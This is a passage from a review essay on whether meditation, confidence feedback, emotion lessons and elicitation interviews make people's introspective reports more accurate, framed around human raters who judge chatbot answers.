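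In the longest trial, mindfulness-based training did not improve metacognition either, although it improved working memory (Böckler and Singer, 2022, *Longitudinal Evidence for Differential Plasticity of Cognitive Functions*). The nine-month training was part of the ReSource Project, which taught attention, compassion and understanding of other people's minds in three-month modules. *Differential benefits of mental training types*, another paper from the project, reports on 332 people, including a group that took the tests without training.

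Baird and colleagues had suggested that self-knowledge about vision might need more intensive training. The longer trial makes that less likely, because there was no improvement on perceptual tasks after nine months. Its metacognition test concerned perception, so it doesn't contradict their memory result. No large trial has yet confirmed or refuted the gain for memory.

### When people rate their own metacognition

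Some newer trials report that meditation improves metacognition, but they measure it by questionnaire. In Thomson and Van Hedger (2025), *Influence of a Brief Online Mindfulness Intervention on Metacognition*, university students either meditated or listened to educational podcasts for 15 minutes a day. After 31 days, the meditators' scores had risen more on a questionnaire about awareness of their own thinking. They did no better than the podcast group on tests of long-term memory, working memory or self-control.

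Students found the meditation more enjoyable, engaging and useful than the podcasts, which could have made their reports about themselves more favorable. Of the 49 students who took the first tests, only 38 completed enough sessions to count. The other 11 had been more anxious and depressed at the start, and had rated their own metacognition lower. A company that trained its raters this way might lose the people who felt they needed it most. The trial was also too small to detect anything but large effects on the tests.

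*Effects of a classical music meditation program on metacognitive awareness and empathy* describes a similar gain after eight weeks, compared with a group that did nothing. People who have just learned to observe their thoughts know what the course was for and may answer accordingly. They may also understand the questions differently than they did before the course, a problem known as response shift. They could even give themselves a lower score because they now notice how often their attention wanders.

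In Schmidt's trial, the average score on one mindfulness questionnaire rose from 54.5 to 67.5 across both groups, but metacognitive efficiency, which was measured with a test, fell in one group and barely changed in the other. A trained observer's impression that they know their mind better is therefore weak evidence that they do.

### Training confidence with feedback and money

In 2019 a team led by Carpenter tried to improve confidence judgments directly rather than through meditation. Over eight practice sessions on a visual task, they gave people feedback on their confidence and paid them more when their confidence matched their accuracy. They paid a control group for getting the task right instead. Metacognitive efficiency rose only in the group paid for accurate confidence, and the improvement carried over to a memory task.

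*Metacognitive Improvement* (Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data and found that efficiency jumped between the first session, before the training, and the second, then stayed level through the remaining practice. Confidence jumped just as suddenly. In the paid group, it was already higher in the first five trials of session two than in the last five of session one. People rarely learn a skill that fast, so Rouy and colleagues looked for something else that had changed between the sessions.

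They found two changes. Payment began in session two, and earlier research had shown that the prospect of a reward can raise confidence without improving performance. The meaning of the confidence scale changed as well. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and the payment for each answer depended on

$$\text{score} = 1 - (a - p)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the probability of being right that the rating represents. With only two options, someone with no idea has a 50% chance, so a rating of 1 would naturally mean $p = 0.5$. It would then score 0.75 whether the guess was right or wrong. From session two, however, a rating of 1 meant "certainly wrong", or $p = 0$. A lucky guess with that rating now scored nothing.

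Participants who understood this had good reason to stop using the bottom of the scale. They would then have only two ratings to distinguish instead of four, which is easier to do consistently. Their measured efficiency could therefore have risen even if they judged their own accuracy no better than before.

Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment with payment in every session and a consistent scale, and the improvement disappeared. The Bayes factor was 0.17, which means the results were about six times as likely if training had no effect as under the alternative they tested. The results met the researchers' preset stopping rule at the first check, after 18 people.

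Only 18 of the 69 people who completed the first session remained, which is a small sample. Rouy and colleagues also reused Carpenter's control group of 32 people, who had followed the old procedure, so the comparison wasn't randomized. The reanalysis is stronger evidence than the replication because it shows that even Carpenter's own participants didn't improve further with practice.

A sudden improvement could still be real. People may be able to report their confidence more accurately as soon as someone pays them for accuracy. Participants in the replication were paid from the start, so it couldn't show what happens when payment begins. If incentives alone work, a developer could use them on factual questions without a training program. The developer would have to define the confidence scale carefully, or raters might learn to maximize their scores instead of reporting their actual confidence.

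### Why a pooled average can look better than a replication

*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It combined 83 results from 46 articles with 5,618 participants and estimated that training improves metacognition by 0.585 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The estimate for metacognitive efficiency alone was 0.619.

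Much of this evidence doesn't address whether meditation makes people better judges of their own accuracy. Thirty-five of the studies used questionnaires or interviews, and only five measured metacognitive efficiency. Nineteen tested classroom teaching, such as showing pupils how to plan and check their work. A child who reports checking their sums more often may have learned something valuable, but we can't infer much from that about whether an adult meditator's confidence is accurate.

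The estimate for mindfulness was only 0.168, based on five studies. Its confidence interval ran from −0.708 to 1.044, which is consistent with anything from considerable harm to a very large benefit. Zhai and colleagues present this comparison as an analysis of questionnaire scores, but the study counts add up to all 46, so it is unclear which measures it covers. Training with feedback had a larger estimated effect (0.870) than training without it (0.390).

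Published studies may also overstate the benefit of training. A trial with 20 people in each group typically reaches statistical significance only if the groups differ by at least 0.64 standard deviations. If journals published only significant results in favor of training, the average published effect from such trials would exceed 0.64 even if the training did nothing. Journals are less selective than that, but Zhai and colleagues found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which often indicates that studies are missing.

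They then adjusted the overall estimate, which fell only to 0.571. The method they name, robust variance estimation, accounts for several results coming from the same study but doesn't estimate what unpublished studies would have shown, so the small drop is less reassuring than it seems.

Pooling studies can't remove a design flaw either. If an experiment's confidence scale changes when training begins, the resulting jump counts as a benefit in a meta-analysis, and pooling a hundred experiments with the same flaw would only make the average look more precise. A replication can fix the flaw, but a small one may miss a modest effect. The few trials with objective tests are more useful than the average of 46 articles for deciding whether meditation would help raters notice their mistakes.

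### Meditation and false memories

Raters sometimes have to explain a choice after making it, and even a confident explanation is no use if they misremember what they were thinking. *Impacts of Mindfulness Meditation on Episodic Memory* (Metres and Nyhus, 2025) reviews 26 papers on meditation and long-term memory. It concludes that mindfulness moderately improves recall and recognition, but may increase or reduce false memories.

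In a standard test of false memory, people study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream". Many later remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Meditation could plausibly make this error less or more common. Closer attention should leave a clearer memory of the words people saw. But someone who has practiced letting thoughts come and go without judging them may be slower to question whether "sleep" came from the list or from their own mind.

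One experiment in the review, in which 34 people saw pictures in a virtual environment, compared 15 minutes of mindful breathing with listening to a story. The breathing exercise made people better at distinguishing what they had seen from what they hadn't, but it had no effect on false memories. We can't learn much from such a brief exercise about trained observers, who might have practiced for years.

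The evidence that meditation improves memory is also mixed. In one carefully matched comparison, meditators were better than non-meditators at freely recalling words after a long delay, but no better when given cues. In another study, 13 minutes of meditation a day improved recognition after eight weeks but not after four. Baird's students didn't recognize more words after their two weeks of classes. Metres and Nyhus warn that many studies are small and methods vary widely.

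None of these experiments required people to remember their own reasons, so they don't show whether meditators would describe a past choice more or less accurately. But they are a reason for developers to check a trained observer's recollections against a record of the original choice.

### What a confidence task may miss

People who expect meditation to help can reasonably object that these experiments test the wrong skill. *Mindful meta awareness* distinguishes monitoring one's mental operations, which can happen without explicit awareness, from noticing what is currently in one's mind. It proposes that meditators cultivate a sustained form of this noticing, which need not be in words. Someone reading a chatbot's answer might notice their irritation as it builds, without stopping to think "I am irritated."

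Baird's students practiced observing their breath and their distractions. This is quite different from rating confidence, which means judging an answer already given, and nobody taught them to judge whether they had seen a word before. On this view, it is surprising that their memory judgments improved at all, and the many null results are no reason to give up on meditation.

In *Recognizing Cognitive Models as Models*, Tormen and Mascarello (2025) argue more ambitiously that some Buddhist practices teach people to see their thoughts and perceptions as constructions of the mind rather than direct views of reality. For example, a person attached to an object may come to see that its attractiveness depends partly on their own inclinations. This ability could help raters, who may find a letter warm partly because of their own mood. Tormen and Mascarello acknowledge that no experiment has yet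 explicitly tested whether meditation develops it.

Retreat studies more directly support the idea that practice changes what people notice. In *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training*, Zanesco, King and colleagues (2013) tested people before and after a month of silent retreat, with about thirteen 45-minute meditation sessions a day. For 32 minutes, participants had to press a button whenever they saw a long line and hold back when they saw a rare short one. They then rated their concentration, effort and motivation.

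Compared with a matched group who stayed home, people on the retreat made fewer mistakes and responded at a steadier pace. They also reported better concentration, though not more effort or motivation. Those whose concentration ratings rose most tended to become the steadiest, so their reports seem to have reflected a real change in performance.

But people can accurately report a change without getting better at introspection. Someone who sleeps badly one night and well the next can correctly report feeling more alert without having become better at judging alertness. To show that introspection had improved, Zanesco and colleagues would have needed to find that felt concentration matched performance more closely after the retreat than before. The participants also chose to go on the retreat, and the control group, although experienced in meditation, did not spend the month there.

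Other evidence also points to steadier attention. In two retreat studies, Zanesco, King and colleagues (2016) found less mind wandering and mindless reading after training. *Investigating the protective effects of mindfulness-based attention training on mind wandering* pooled five studies of a short course. People without training reported more mind wandering and less awareness of it over time, while those who took the course stayed about the same. Their response times also became steadier. The comparison groups received no training, so expectations may account for some of the difference in self-reports.

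Steadier attention could improve preference labels. A rater who notices that their mind wandered halfway through a long answer can go back and read it properly, even if they are no better at explaining their choice.

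## Does meditation make reports of bodily feeling and emotion more accurate?

Psychologists often test introspection with reports about the body, because they can compare these with measurements of heartbeat, breathing or sense of touch. Meditators ought to do well on such tests. *Interoceptive awareness in experienced meditators* (Khalsa, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2008) reports that most meditation traditions include attention to bodily sensations, and many teach that it sharpens awareness of the body, thoughts and emotions.

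### Rating twenty parts of the body

*Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy* (Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the most encouraging results for trained observers. The study included 38 people with between one hour and 15,000 hours of meditation experience. They spent about half an hour on a body scan, moving their attention through the body and noticing what they felt, and then rated how clear or intense the sensations had been in 20 regions, from 1 to 9. Everyone had to use the whole scale, so people who felt more everywhere gained no advantage.

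The researchers compared these ratings with a ranking from earlier research that gave equal weight to two measures. One is the smallest gap at which people can feel two points on the skin as separate. The other is the area of brain surface that responds to touch on each body region, adjusted for the region's size. The thumb and lips rank highest, and the back and thigh lowest.

A correlation of 1 would mean that someone's ratings matched the ranking perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated to it. The average correlation was 0.44 for the nine most experienced meditators, who averaged 7,231 hours of practice, and −0.11 for the nine least experienced, who averaged 28 hours. Across all 38 people, the correlation was higher in those with more practice. It rose with the logarithm of hours practiced (r = 0.45), so the difference between 10 and 100 hours was associated with about as much improvement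 as the difference between 1,000 and 10,000.

Fox and colleagues didn't assign anyone to meditate, so people who feel their bodies clearly may be more likely to keep meditating. Age probably doesn't explain the result, even though the experts averaged 50 years old and the novices 29. When the researchers compared the people with the most and the least practice in body scanning, both groups averaged 43 years old, but the correlation was 0.58 in the most practiced group and 0.12 in the least practiced.

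The ranking is a bigger problem, because Fox and colleagues never measured their participants' own sensitivity. The touch thresholds came from 48 other people with an average age of 22, and the brain measurements came from 126 neurosurgery patients. A participant whose sensitivity differed from the average would therefore score worse for describing it correctly.

The ranking also reflects how finely people can feel touch in each region, not how much they felt there that day. The novices gave their highest ratings to the back, abdomen and chest. After half an hour of keeping still, their strongest sensations could well have been a stiff back and the movement of the chest.

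The experts may also have learned what to expect. Body-scan teachers say that sensations tend to be clear in the fingertips and face and dull in the back and legs, which is close to the ranking. Someone who has heard this for years could sincerely report it without observing anything more accurately. Comparing people by their body-scan practice removes the age gap but makes this problem worse, because the groups then differ most in how much of this teaching they have heard. Fox and colleagues also found that hours of other kinds of meditation predicted a better match, which counts somewhat against this explanation unless people's other teachers told them the same things.

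A randomized experiment on touch by Mirams and colleagues, reviewed in *The relationship between mindfulness and objective measures of body awareness* (Treves, Tello and colleagues, 2019), avoids most of these problems. Mirams's team had 31 people practice body scans for a week while another 31 listened to stories, then asked both groups whether they felt a barely detectable vibration on one finger. The body scans significantly improved performance. This is good evidence that a short practice can sharpen touch, but feeling a vibration is perception of the outside world and may have little to do with knowing one's own mind.

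### Feeling the heart and the breath

Khalsa and colleagues tested 30 meditators, all with at least 15 years of practice, and 17 people who had never meditated. They matched the groups for age, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in how well people detected their heartbeats in *Interoceptive awareness declines with age* (Khalsa, Rudrauf and Tranel). Participants lay with their eyes closed and heard tones either in time with their pulse or 0.4 seconds later. Without taking their pulse, they had to say whether the tones matched their heartbeats.

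The meditators did no better than the others, whether they breathed normally or used a slow yogic breath. The task was hard for everyone, and no more than 35% of any group beat chance on both visits. Yet the meditators rated their own performance higher and the task easier than the others did. On an easy version, where people could feel their pulse at the wrist, all the groups rated themselves about the same, so the meditators weren't just generous raters.

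Either the meditators overrated themselves or the others underrated themselves. Khalsa and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because the meditators' average rating was closer to their average score than the others' was, once both were on a common scale. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Even if it is real, it is a difference in group averages, so it doesn't show that the meditators who rated themselves highly also scored highly. A developer would need to know whether they did to decide whose reports to trust.

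A resting heartbeat may be too faint for anyone to feel reliably, however well trained. So Khalsa, Rudrauf and colleagues (2020), in *The practice of meditation is not associated with improved interoceptive awareness*, gave 15 meditators and 15 matched non-meditators infusions of a drug similar to adrenaline. Participants turned a dial to show changes in their sensations of heartbeat and breathing. At higher doses the meditators tended to report changes sooner, and they felt their heartbeat across more of the body. But they were no more accurate than the non-meditators at any dose.

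Meditators usually watch their breath rather than their heart, so breathing might be a fairer test. In *Follow your breath* (2013), Daubenmier and colleagues had meditators and non-meditators breathe through a tube with varying resistance to airflow. The groups were about equally good overall at detecting the resistance and judging its strength. Meditators did better at one level of resistance, and at tracking the depth of their breathing with a dial when nothing distracted them. These differences could reflect real but narrow skills, or they could be chance findings, since the team made several comparisons.

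The best evidence that practice improves heartbeat perception comes from the ReSource Project, the nine-month training program that failed to improve metacognition. In *Taking time to feel our body* (2017), Bornemann and Singer report that trained participants got steadily better at counting their heartbeats. They improved by 0.17 standard deviations after six months and 0.27 after nine, while 84 people who took the tests without training didn't improve. The nine-month gain would move an average person to about the 61st percentile. In his thesis, *Body awareness, voluntary physiological regulation, and their modulation by contemplative mental training* (2017), Bornemann argues that earlier trials found nothing because they were too short and too small to detect such slow progress.

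That is plausible, but counting heartbeats is a flawed test. The usual score is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{recorded beats} - \text{counted beats}|}{\text{recorded beats}}$$

Suppose Ruth is asked to count her heartbeats for 30 seconds, and her heart beats 35 times. She feels none of the beats, but she guesses that a heart beats about once a second and answers 30. Her score is 0.86 out of 1. Sommerfeldt (2023), in *Subjective Experience-Physiology Coherence*, notes that scores on heartbeat-counting tasks are related to people's beliefs about their heart rate and to IQ.

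ReSource participants may therefore have become better guessers, and they may also have tried harder than untrained people. The program's three modules improved scores about equally, though only one focused mainly on attention and the body. Bornemann points out that all three used bodily sensations to some extent, which could explain the similar gains, but so could greater effort. Direct practice doesn't settle the question either. *The Effects of a 3-Week Heartbeat Perception Training on Interoceptive Abilities* (Schillings, Karanassios and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 people who received weekly heartbeat feedback with 20 controls, and scores tended to rise in both groups.

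### Do feelings match the body?

Raters have to report something more like an emotion than a heartbeat. In 2010, Sze and colleagues had people continuously rate how they felt while watching four films, and measured the time between their heartbeats. Experienced meditators' ratings corresponded most closely to these measurements, followed by dancers' ratings and then those of people with neither kind of training.

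This is one of the more promising results, since it concerns feelings as they happen. But the groups were small (21 meditators and 21 untrained controls), and people already attuned to their bodies may be more likely to take up meditation or dance. Meditators might also pay attention to their heartbeat when someone asks how they feel, which would make their ratings track their heart rate more closely without necessarily making them better judges of their emotions.

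It isn't clear that an accurate report of emotion should match heart activity. In *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) describe a long disagreement among theorists. Some think an emotion such as anger is a central mechanism that drives feelings, behavior and bodily responses together. Others think these responses occur fairly independently, and that people recognize an emotion when enough of them happen to fit it. On the second view, someone who feels angry but smiles and has a steady pulse may still be reporting their anger accurately, so a poor match between feeling and heartbeat needn't be a failure of introspection.

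Sommerfeldt tested whether a brief mindfulness training would make people's feelings correspond more closely to their physiology, and found no significant effect. The pandemic had cut the sample from a planned 260 people to 120, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

People without special training can already report their emotions quite accurately when the emotions are strong. Before the ReSource training began, participants spent five minutes in a virtual room where guns went off, giant spiders appeared and the floor collapsed. They then watched the events again on a screen and rated how aroused they had felt at each moment. Bornemann reports that these ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with how much the participants' skin had sweated at the time, rising to 0.64 for the most intense periods.

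He takes this as a reason to trust people's memory of their emotions more than Nisbett and Wilson would have. Yet a participant who saw the floor collapse on the screen could have inferred that they must have been frightened, just as Nisbett and Wilson thought people infer their reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. Reports from people who were better at counting heartbeats matched their bodily responses slightly better (r = 0.19 for sweating), but heartbeat counting explains less than 4% of the variation between people in how well the two matched. So even if meditation improves heartbeat perception, we shouldn't expect that alone to make reports of emotion much more accurate.

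### What the studies show together

In 2019 Treves and colleagues combined 15 studies with 879 participants and found that mindfulness was associated with slightly more accurate body awareness, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate for heartbeat tasks was 0.13, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. When they analyzed each type of study separately, only the randomized trials showed a significant benefit, and 226 of the 505 people in those trials were from ReSource.

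*Mindfulness and Objective Measures of Body Awareness* (2025), a later and much larger preregistered analysis, covers 41 studies and 2,411 people. It found an average correlation of 0.13 between mindfulness and accuracy, which means that mindfulness accounts for less than 2% of the differences in accuracy.

The studies also disagree a great deal, which the average conceals. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new study of this kind would probably fall, runs from −0.36 to 0.62. At one end, mindful people would be clearly less accurate than others. At the other, they would be much more accurate. The interval is roughly

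$$\bar{r} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation, $\tau$ is how much the true correlation varies from study to study, and $SE$ is the uncertainty about the average. The reported p-value of 0.002 implies an $SE$ of about 0.04, while the width of the interval requires a $\tau$ of about 0.25. So nearly all of the width comes from differences between studies. Running more studies of the same kind would pin down the average but would hardly narrow the interval. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 30% of them would be below zero.

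The studies used different tasks, kinds of practice and comparison groups, and most got low quality ratings in the analysis, especially for how they measured body awareness, so this doesn't mean that meditation worsens body awareness in three people in ten. But a developer training a panel of raters couldn't tell from the average whether that particular training would help.

Two further findings cast doubt on the small positive average. The analysis found signs of publication bias, so disappointing results may be missing. The effect also came mainly from comparisons between long-term meditators and other people, and from indirect tests, which don't compare a report directly with the bodily signal it describes. Treves and colleagues classed both Fox's touch ratings and Sze's film study as indirect. The most encouraging results therefore come disproportionately from studies where people chose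 to meditate and where it is debatable what an accurate report would have been.

### Why people can feel more perceptive than they are

The evidence is more consistent when researchers ask people how aware of their bodies they are. *A meta-analysis of the effects of mindfulness meditation training on self-reported interoception* (2025) combined 29 randomized trials with 2,191 people. Training raised self-reported body awareness by 0.31 standard deviations compared with control groups (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). There was no evidence of publication bias.

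Subtracting 0.13 from 0.31 does not measure self-deception, because 0.13 is a correlation, partly from studies of people who had chosen to meditate, and 0.31 is a difference between randomized groups. To compare felt and actual improvement, researchers have to measure both in the same people.

ReSource did this, and its participants made fairly modest claims about their own abilities. After three months, the largest change they reported was in using attention to the body to calm themselves down (0.72 standard deviations). They didn't report noticing significantly more bodily sensations, and their heartbeat counting hadn't significantly improved by then either. Some of the benefit people report on these questionnaires may therefore be real but unrelated to accuracy.

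Still, meditators could come to feel more perceptive without being so. Someone who attends closely to their chest will probably feel more there, including flutters and twitches that aren't heartbeats, and in daily life they get no feedback on which sensations were heartbeats. Practice may also make bodily sensations more familiar and less unpleasant, so that observing them seems easier. Expectations and response shift could also raise the scores, as they could when people rated their own metacognition.

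Villar (2026) found that mind-body training didn't make people better at counting their heartbeats but did improve their insight into how well they perceive their bodies (interoceptive metacognition). If other researchers confirm this, training could help people recognize when their bodily reports are unreliable, which would be useful even if the reports got no better.

### Telling emotions apart

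Raters rarely need to know their heart rate, but they may need to know what they are feeling. Suppose a rater dislikes the two-line refusal to the brother who wants a loan. They might be irritated by its curt tone, or feel guilty about a relative they once turned down. The irritation is at least about the response, unlike the guilt. A rater who notices only that they feel bad can't tell which one is affecting their choice.

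Emotional granularity, or emotion differentiation, is the skill of telling one's feelings apart. *Cultivating Emotional Granularity* describes people low in this skill as just feeling bad, while others can tell anger from fear, exhaustion or loneliness. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that mindfulness could train the skill.

There is little direct evidence. *Emotional Nuance*, a review, describes one study, without a control group, in which people got better at distinguishing negative emotions after a mindfulness course and were still better four months later. The improvement was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how much negative emotion people felt. For positive emotions, an improvement appeared only at the four-month follow-up, but it remained significant after a similar adjustment.

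A control group is especially important here because people may improve just by reporting their emotions often. In *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, granularity rose over two weeks as participants repeatedly recorded their feelings in daily life. A rater might gain as much from keeping a detailed emotional diary as from taking up meditation.

However, the usual measure of granularity has a serious flaw. Researchers ask people to rate several similar emotions on many occasions and check whether the ratings rise and fall together. Someone whose anger and sadness ratings always do so gets a low score, but someone who answers at random gets a high one because random ratings are unrelated to each other. A rise in scores over two weeks could therefore mean that people were making finer distinctions, or that they had grown tired of the questions and were answering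 carelessly. The score also doesn't show whether someone who reported anger rather than sadness was right.

The most convincing improvement came from a lesson about emotions. In *From Knowledge to Differentiation*, Vedernikova, Kuppens and Erbas (2021) assigned 120 people to either the lesson or a control condition. Participants rated how they would feel in various scenarios before and after, and those who took the lesson became better than the control group at distinguishing negative emotions. They may have learned how emotion words differ rather than how to observe their own feelings, and reactions to imagined scenarios are easier to sort than a mixed reaction to a real letter. But the evidence for a lesson like this is better than the evidence for meditation, and giving it to raters would cost a developer far less than months of meditation training.

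## Can a structured interview show people how they made a choice?

An elicitation interview takes raters back to a judgment they have already made, whereas a lesson about emotion words prepares them before they judge anything. The idea behind the interview is that people miss much of what happens while they choose, but keep memories of it that the right questions can recover.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) give an everyday example in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*. You probably didn't try to memorize your first thought this morning. You may still be able to recall it, but most likely only by imagining yourself back in bed at the moment you woke up.

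### An interview about one choice

Suppose a rater, Tom, has just picked the warm letter to the brother over the two-line refusal. If someone asked him why, he would say it was kinder. A trained interviewer would avoid asking why, because that encourages people to justify themselves.

The interviewer first focuses on one event, the choice Tom made a minute ago, rather than on how he usually compares answers. With both letters hidden, the interviewer asks him to return to the moment they appeared, and to see the screen and hear the sounds in the room again. Tom says he doesn't remember anything in particular, as people usually do at the start of these interviews.

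The interviewer then watches for signs that Tom is reliving the moment and not just commenting on it. His eyes drift into empty space, his speech slows, and he starts to gesture and name concrete things. "I see a list" is a good sign, but "I usually skim" is a bad one, even though both are in the present tense. If the signs fade, the interviewer asks for a detail that Tom can give only by returning to the scene in his mind.

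The interviewer now asks him about the choice itself, starting with what happens when he sees the two letters. He says he reads the short one, then goes to the long one. Asked what he looks at there, he says his eye goes to a neat list of budget steps and he feels his shoulders drop. These questions direct his attention to a moment without suggesting what it contained.

Tom remarks that anyone in that situation deserves some kindness. This is a general belief, so the interviewer brings him back to the list and asks what happened next. Tom says he clicked without reading the last paragraph. The interviewer takes him through the sequence again in smaller steps and asks how he knew he had decided.

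If Tom's account is right, he made his choice out of relief at a tidy list and came up with "kinder" afterwards. A developer would want to know that. But the account would sound equally convincing if Tom had made it up during the interview, so it needs an outside check.

### The face experiment with an interview

Petitmengin and colleagues used Johansson and Hall's photo-swapping trick as their check. They recruited 30 management and engineering students who had no training in the method. Each student was meant to choose one face from each of 15 pairs of women's faces and describe six of the choices, three of which involved a secret swap.

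In two of the three swaps, the experimenter immediately handed the student the wrong photo and asked them to look at it carefully and explain their choice. In the other, the photo lay face down during a 17- to 45-minute elicitation interview with the experimenter, and the student turned it over afterward.

| Response to the swap | With interview | Without interview |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on seeing the photo | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
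| Clearly identified it around the time the experimenter revealed the trick | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Showed weaker signs of having noticed | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Didn't detect it | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |
| Total | 25 | 48 |

Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview. Without one they detected 33%, which is close to the rate in the original experiments. Elsewhere the paper counts 24 swaps with an interview and 46 without, which would make the rates 83% and 35%.

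The weaker signs include cases where a student said they had noticed nothing but then picked out the right photo, sometimes along with wrong ones. Leaving these out makes the contrast sharper, at 68% against 19%. But even after the interview, only eight students objected when they turned the photo over. Some of the others may have noticed and kept quiet, as many people did in the pupil experiments.

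Each student's session ended as soon as they objected on seeing a photo, so only students who hadn't objected to the earlier swaps saw the later ones. These students may have been worse at noticing swaps, which complicates the comparison. The first swap avoids this problem because all 30 students saw it. Eight of the nine who had an interview at that point detected it, compared with nine of the 21 who didn't. If the interview made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

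The effect therefore doesn't depend on the stopping rule, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's p-value of less than one in a million suggests. The paper calculates it as if the detection rate without an interview were exactly one third, but that rate is an estimate from a few dozen trials.

### Could memory explain the result?

Someone who has spent half an hour picturing a face is well placed to notice when they are shown a different one. Petitmengin and colleagues largely accept this, and attribute the higher detection rate to their repeated requests to recall the pictures and the moment of choice. They think their many other questions explain why the interviews produced such detailed descriptions.

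They can rule out one version of the memory explanation. Students didn't know in advance which choices would lead to an interview, and spent no longer on those choices than on the others (2.9 seconds on average, compared with 3.5). So they probably weren't memorizing the faces more carefully. They also went at least 17 minutes without seeing the photo, which should have given them more time to forget it. The interview must have helped them when they tried to recall the faces. It is unclear whether asking how they had chosen helped, or whether picturing the face would have been enough.

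The two groups also described their choices at different times. Students who had an interview did so before they saw the wrong photo. Students who had no interview explained their choice with the wrong photo in front of them, so they could have taken their reasons directly from it. Videos show them looking back and forth between the photo and the experimenter.

The experiment lacked two comparison groups that could have separated these explanations. One would have pictured the chosen face repeatedly for half an hour without discussing how they chose it. The other would have spent a minute explaining their choice with the photo face down. If the second group had done as well as the interviewed students, developers could get much of the interview's benefit by hiding both answers while raters explain their choices.

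The interview's failures also suggest that remembering the faces was important. All eight students who objected immediately after an interview had described keeping some trace of one face in mind while looking at the other, and for seven of them the trace was a mental picture. Petitmengin and colleagues analyzed four interviews that didn't lead to detection. All four students had chosen by feeling, for example by imagining whether they would want to talk to the woman, and none described keeping a mental picture. Four cases are very few, but choosing the kinder letter seems more like choosing by feeling than like comparing noses, so the method may work least well on the judgments where raters need it most.

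The interview may also have made students more willing to object. Marchant and colleagues found that people report more swaps when they distrust the experimenter. An interviewer who spends half an hour taking students' experience seriously might encourage them to trust themselves over the photo in their hand. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest a similar effect, and don't treat it as a rival explanation.

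### Remembering a choice and explaining it

Petitmengin and colleagues also infer that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable, because the students could recall the moment of choice well enough to catch the swap. This conclusion matters more for rating, but people can remember which letter they chose and still be wrong about what made them choose it.

One published transcript illustrates the problem. A student called Rodolphe chose a face in two seconds and then described the choice for seventeen and a half minutes. He said he had looked over the first face from top to bottom and felt frustrated and heavy in the lungs because his school had so few women like her. He had looked over the second face in the same way and then returned to the first, this time imagining her sitting on a high stool in front of a tall photographer, in a room with a window, probably in a small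 town. Partway through the description, he said he was exaggerating his feelings so that the interviewer could interpret them.

Then he turned the photo over and said that it wasn't the one he had chosen. He was right, but remembering the face is no evidence that he had imagined the photographer while choosing. Parts of his account may be accurate, since a quick impression can take a long time to put into words, but we can't tell from the swap which parts.

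Decision times offer a better check. Students who described their choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, while those who described difficulty had taken 4.5 seconds. Their reports therefore agreed with an independent measurement. This is encouraging, though a person can tell a quick decision from a struggle without knowing what determined the choice. Petitmengin and colleagues also suggest recording eye movements, which would show whether someone who reports starting with the left-hand face did.

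Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, developed a method that could test explanations of this kind. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer each person's decision process from their choices, and compared it with the person's report.

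A developer could do the same with raters. If Tom says he chooses kind letters but a model shows that his choices follow length, his explanation is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. The developer could then test whether elicitation interviews make raters' explanations match the model more closely. But such a model needs many choices from the same person, while an elicitation interview examines only one. Relief at a tidy list might have decided Tom's choice today without affecting most of his others.

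### Training the interviewer or the rater

The students in the face experiment weren't trained introspective observers. They relied on the interviewer's expertise and didn't seem to acquire it themselves. Petitmengin and colleagues report that students who had already had an interview were no better at detecting later swaps without one. They conclude that recalling a moment and attending to how it unfolded are skills that take more than one session to learn. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether longer training would teach these skills.

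In a 2021 study, untrained people used a written guide to interview themselves, and the improvement in detection did not replicate. This is a reason to doubt that a developer could get the same benefit by adding a list of questions to the rater's screen. The study didn't test whether a skilled interviewer's results would replicate, because it removed the interviewer.

In *Can we trust the phenomenological interview?*, Høffding, Martiny and Roepstorff (2021) defend a related kind of interview in which the person interviewed needs no training. The interviewer draws out detailed descriptions and then interprets them. They contrast this with a research tradition that trains people to report their own experience more accurately. The distinction matters for the proposal to use trained introspective observers as raters because the 80% figure, even if we accept it, supports employing skilled interviewers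 rather than choosing raters who have practiced introspection.

### Learning to describe a moment with a beeper

Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES), developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, does train the person who reports. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random during their day, and at each beep they note what was in their awareness just before it. *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* (Lapping-Carr and Heavey, 2017) describes a typical day as about six beeps over three hours, followed by an interview within 24 hours. Participants repeat this on 4 to 10 days.

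The interviewer begins by asking what, if anything, the person was experiencing at the moment of the beep. The rest of the interview clarifies the answer. If a participant reports feeling sad, they might mean a heaviness in their arms, an emotion with no location in the body, or only a thought about a sad event. The interviewer isn't interested in what caused the experience. If a beep had sounded as Tom reached the budget list, DES might have captured his relief before he had any reason to justify it, but it wouldn't have shown that the relief made him click.

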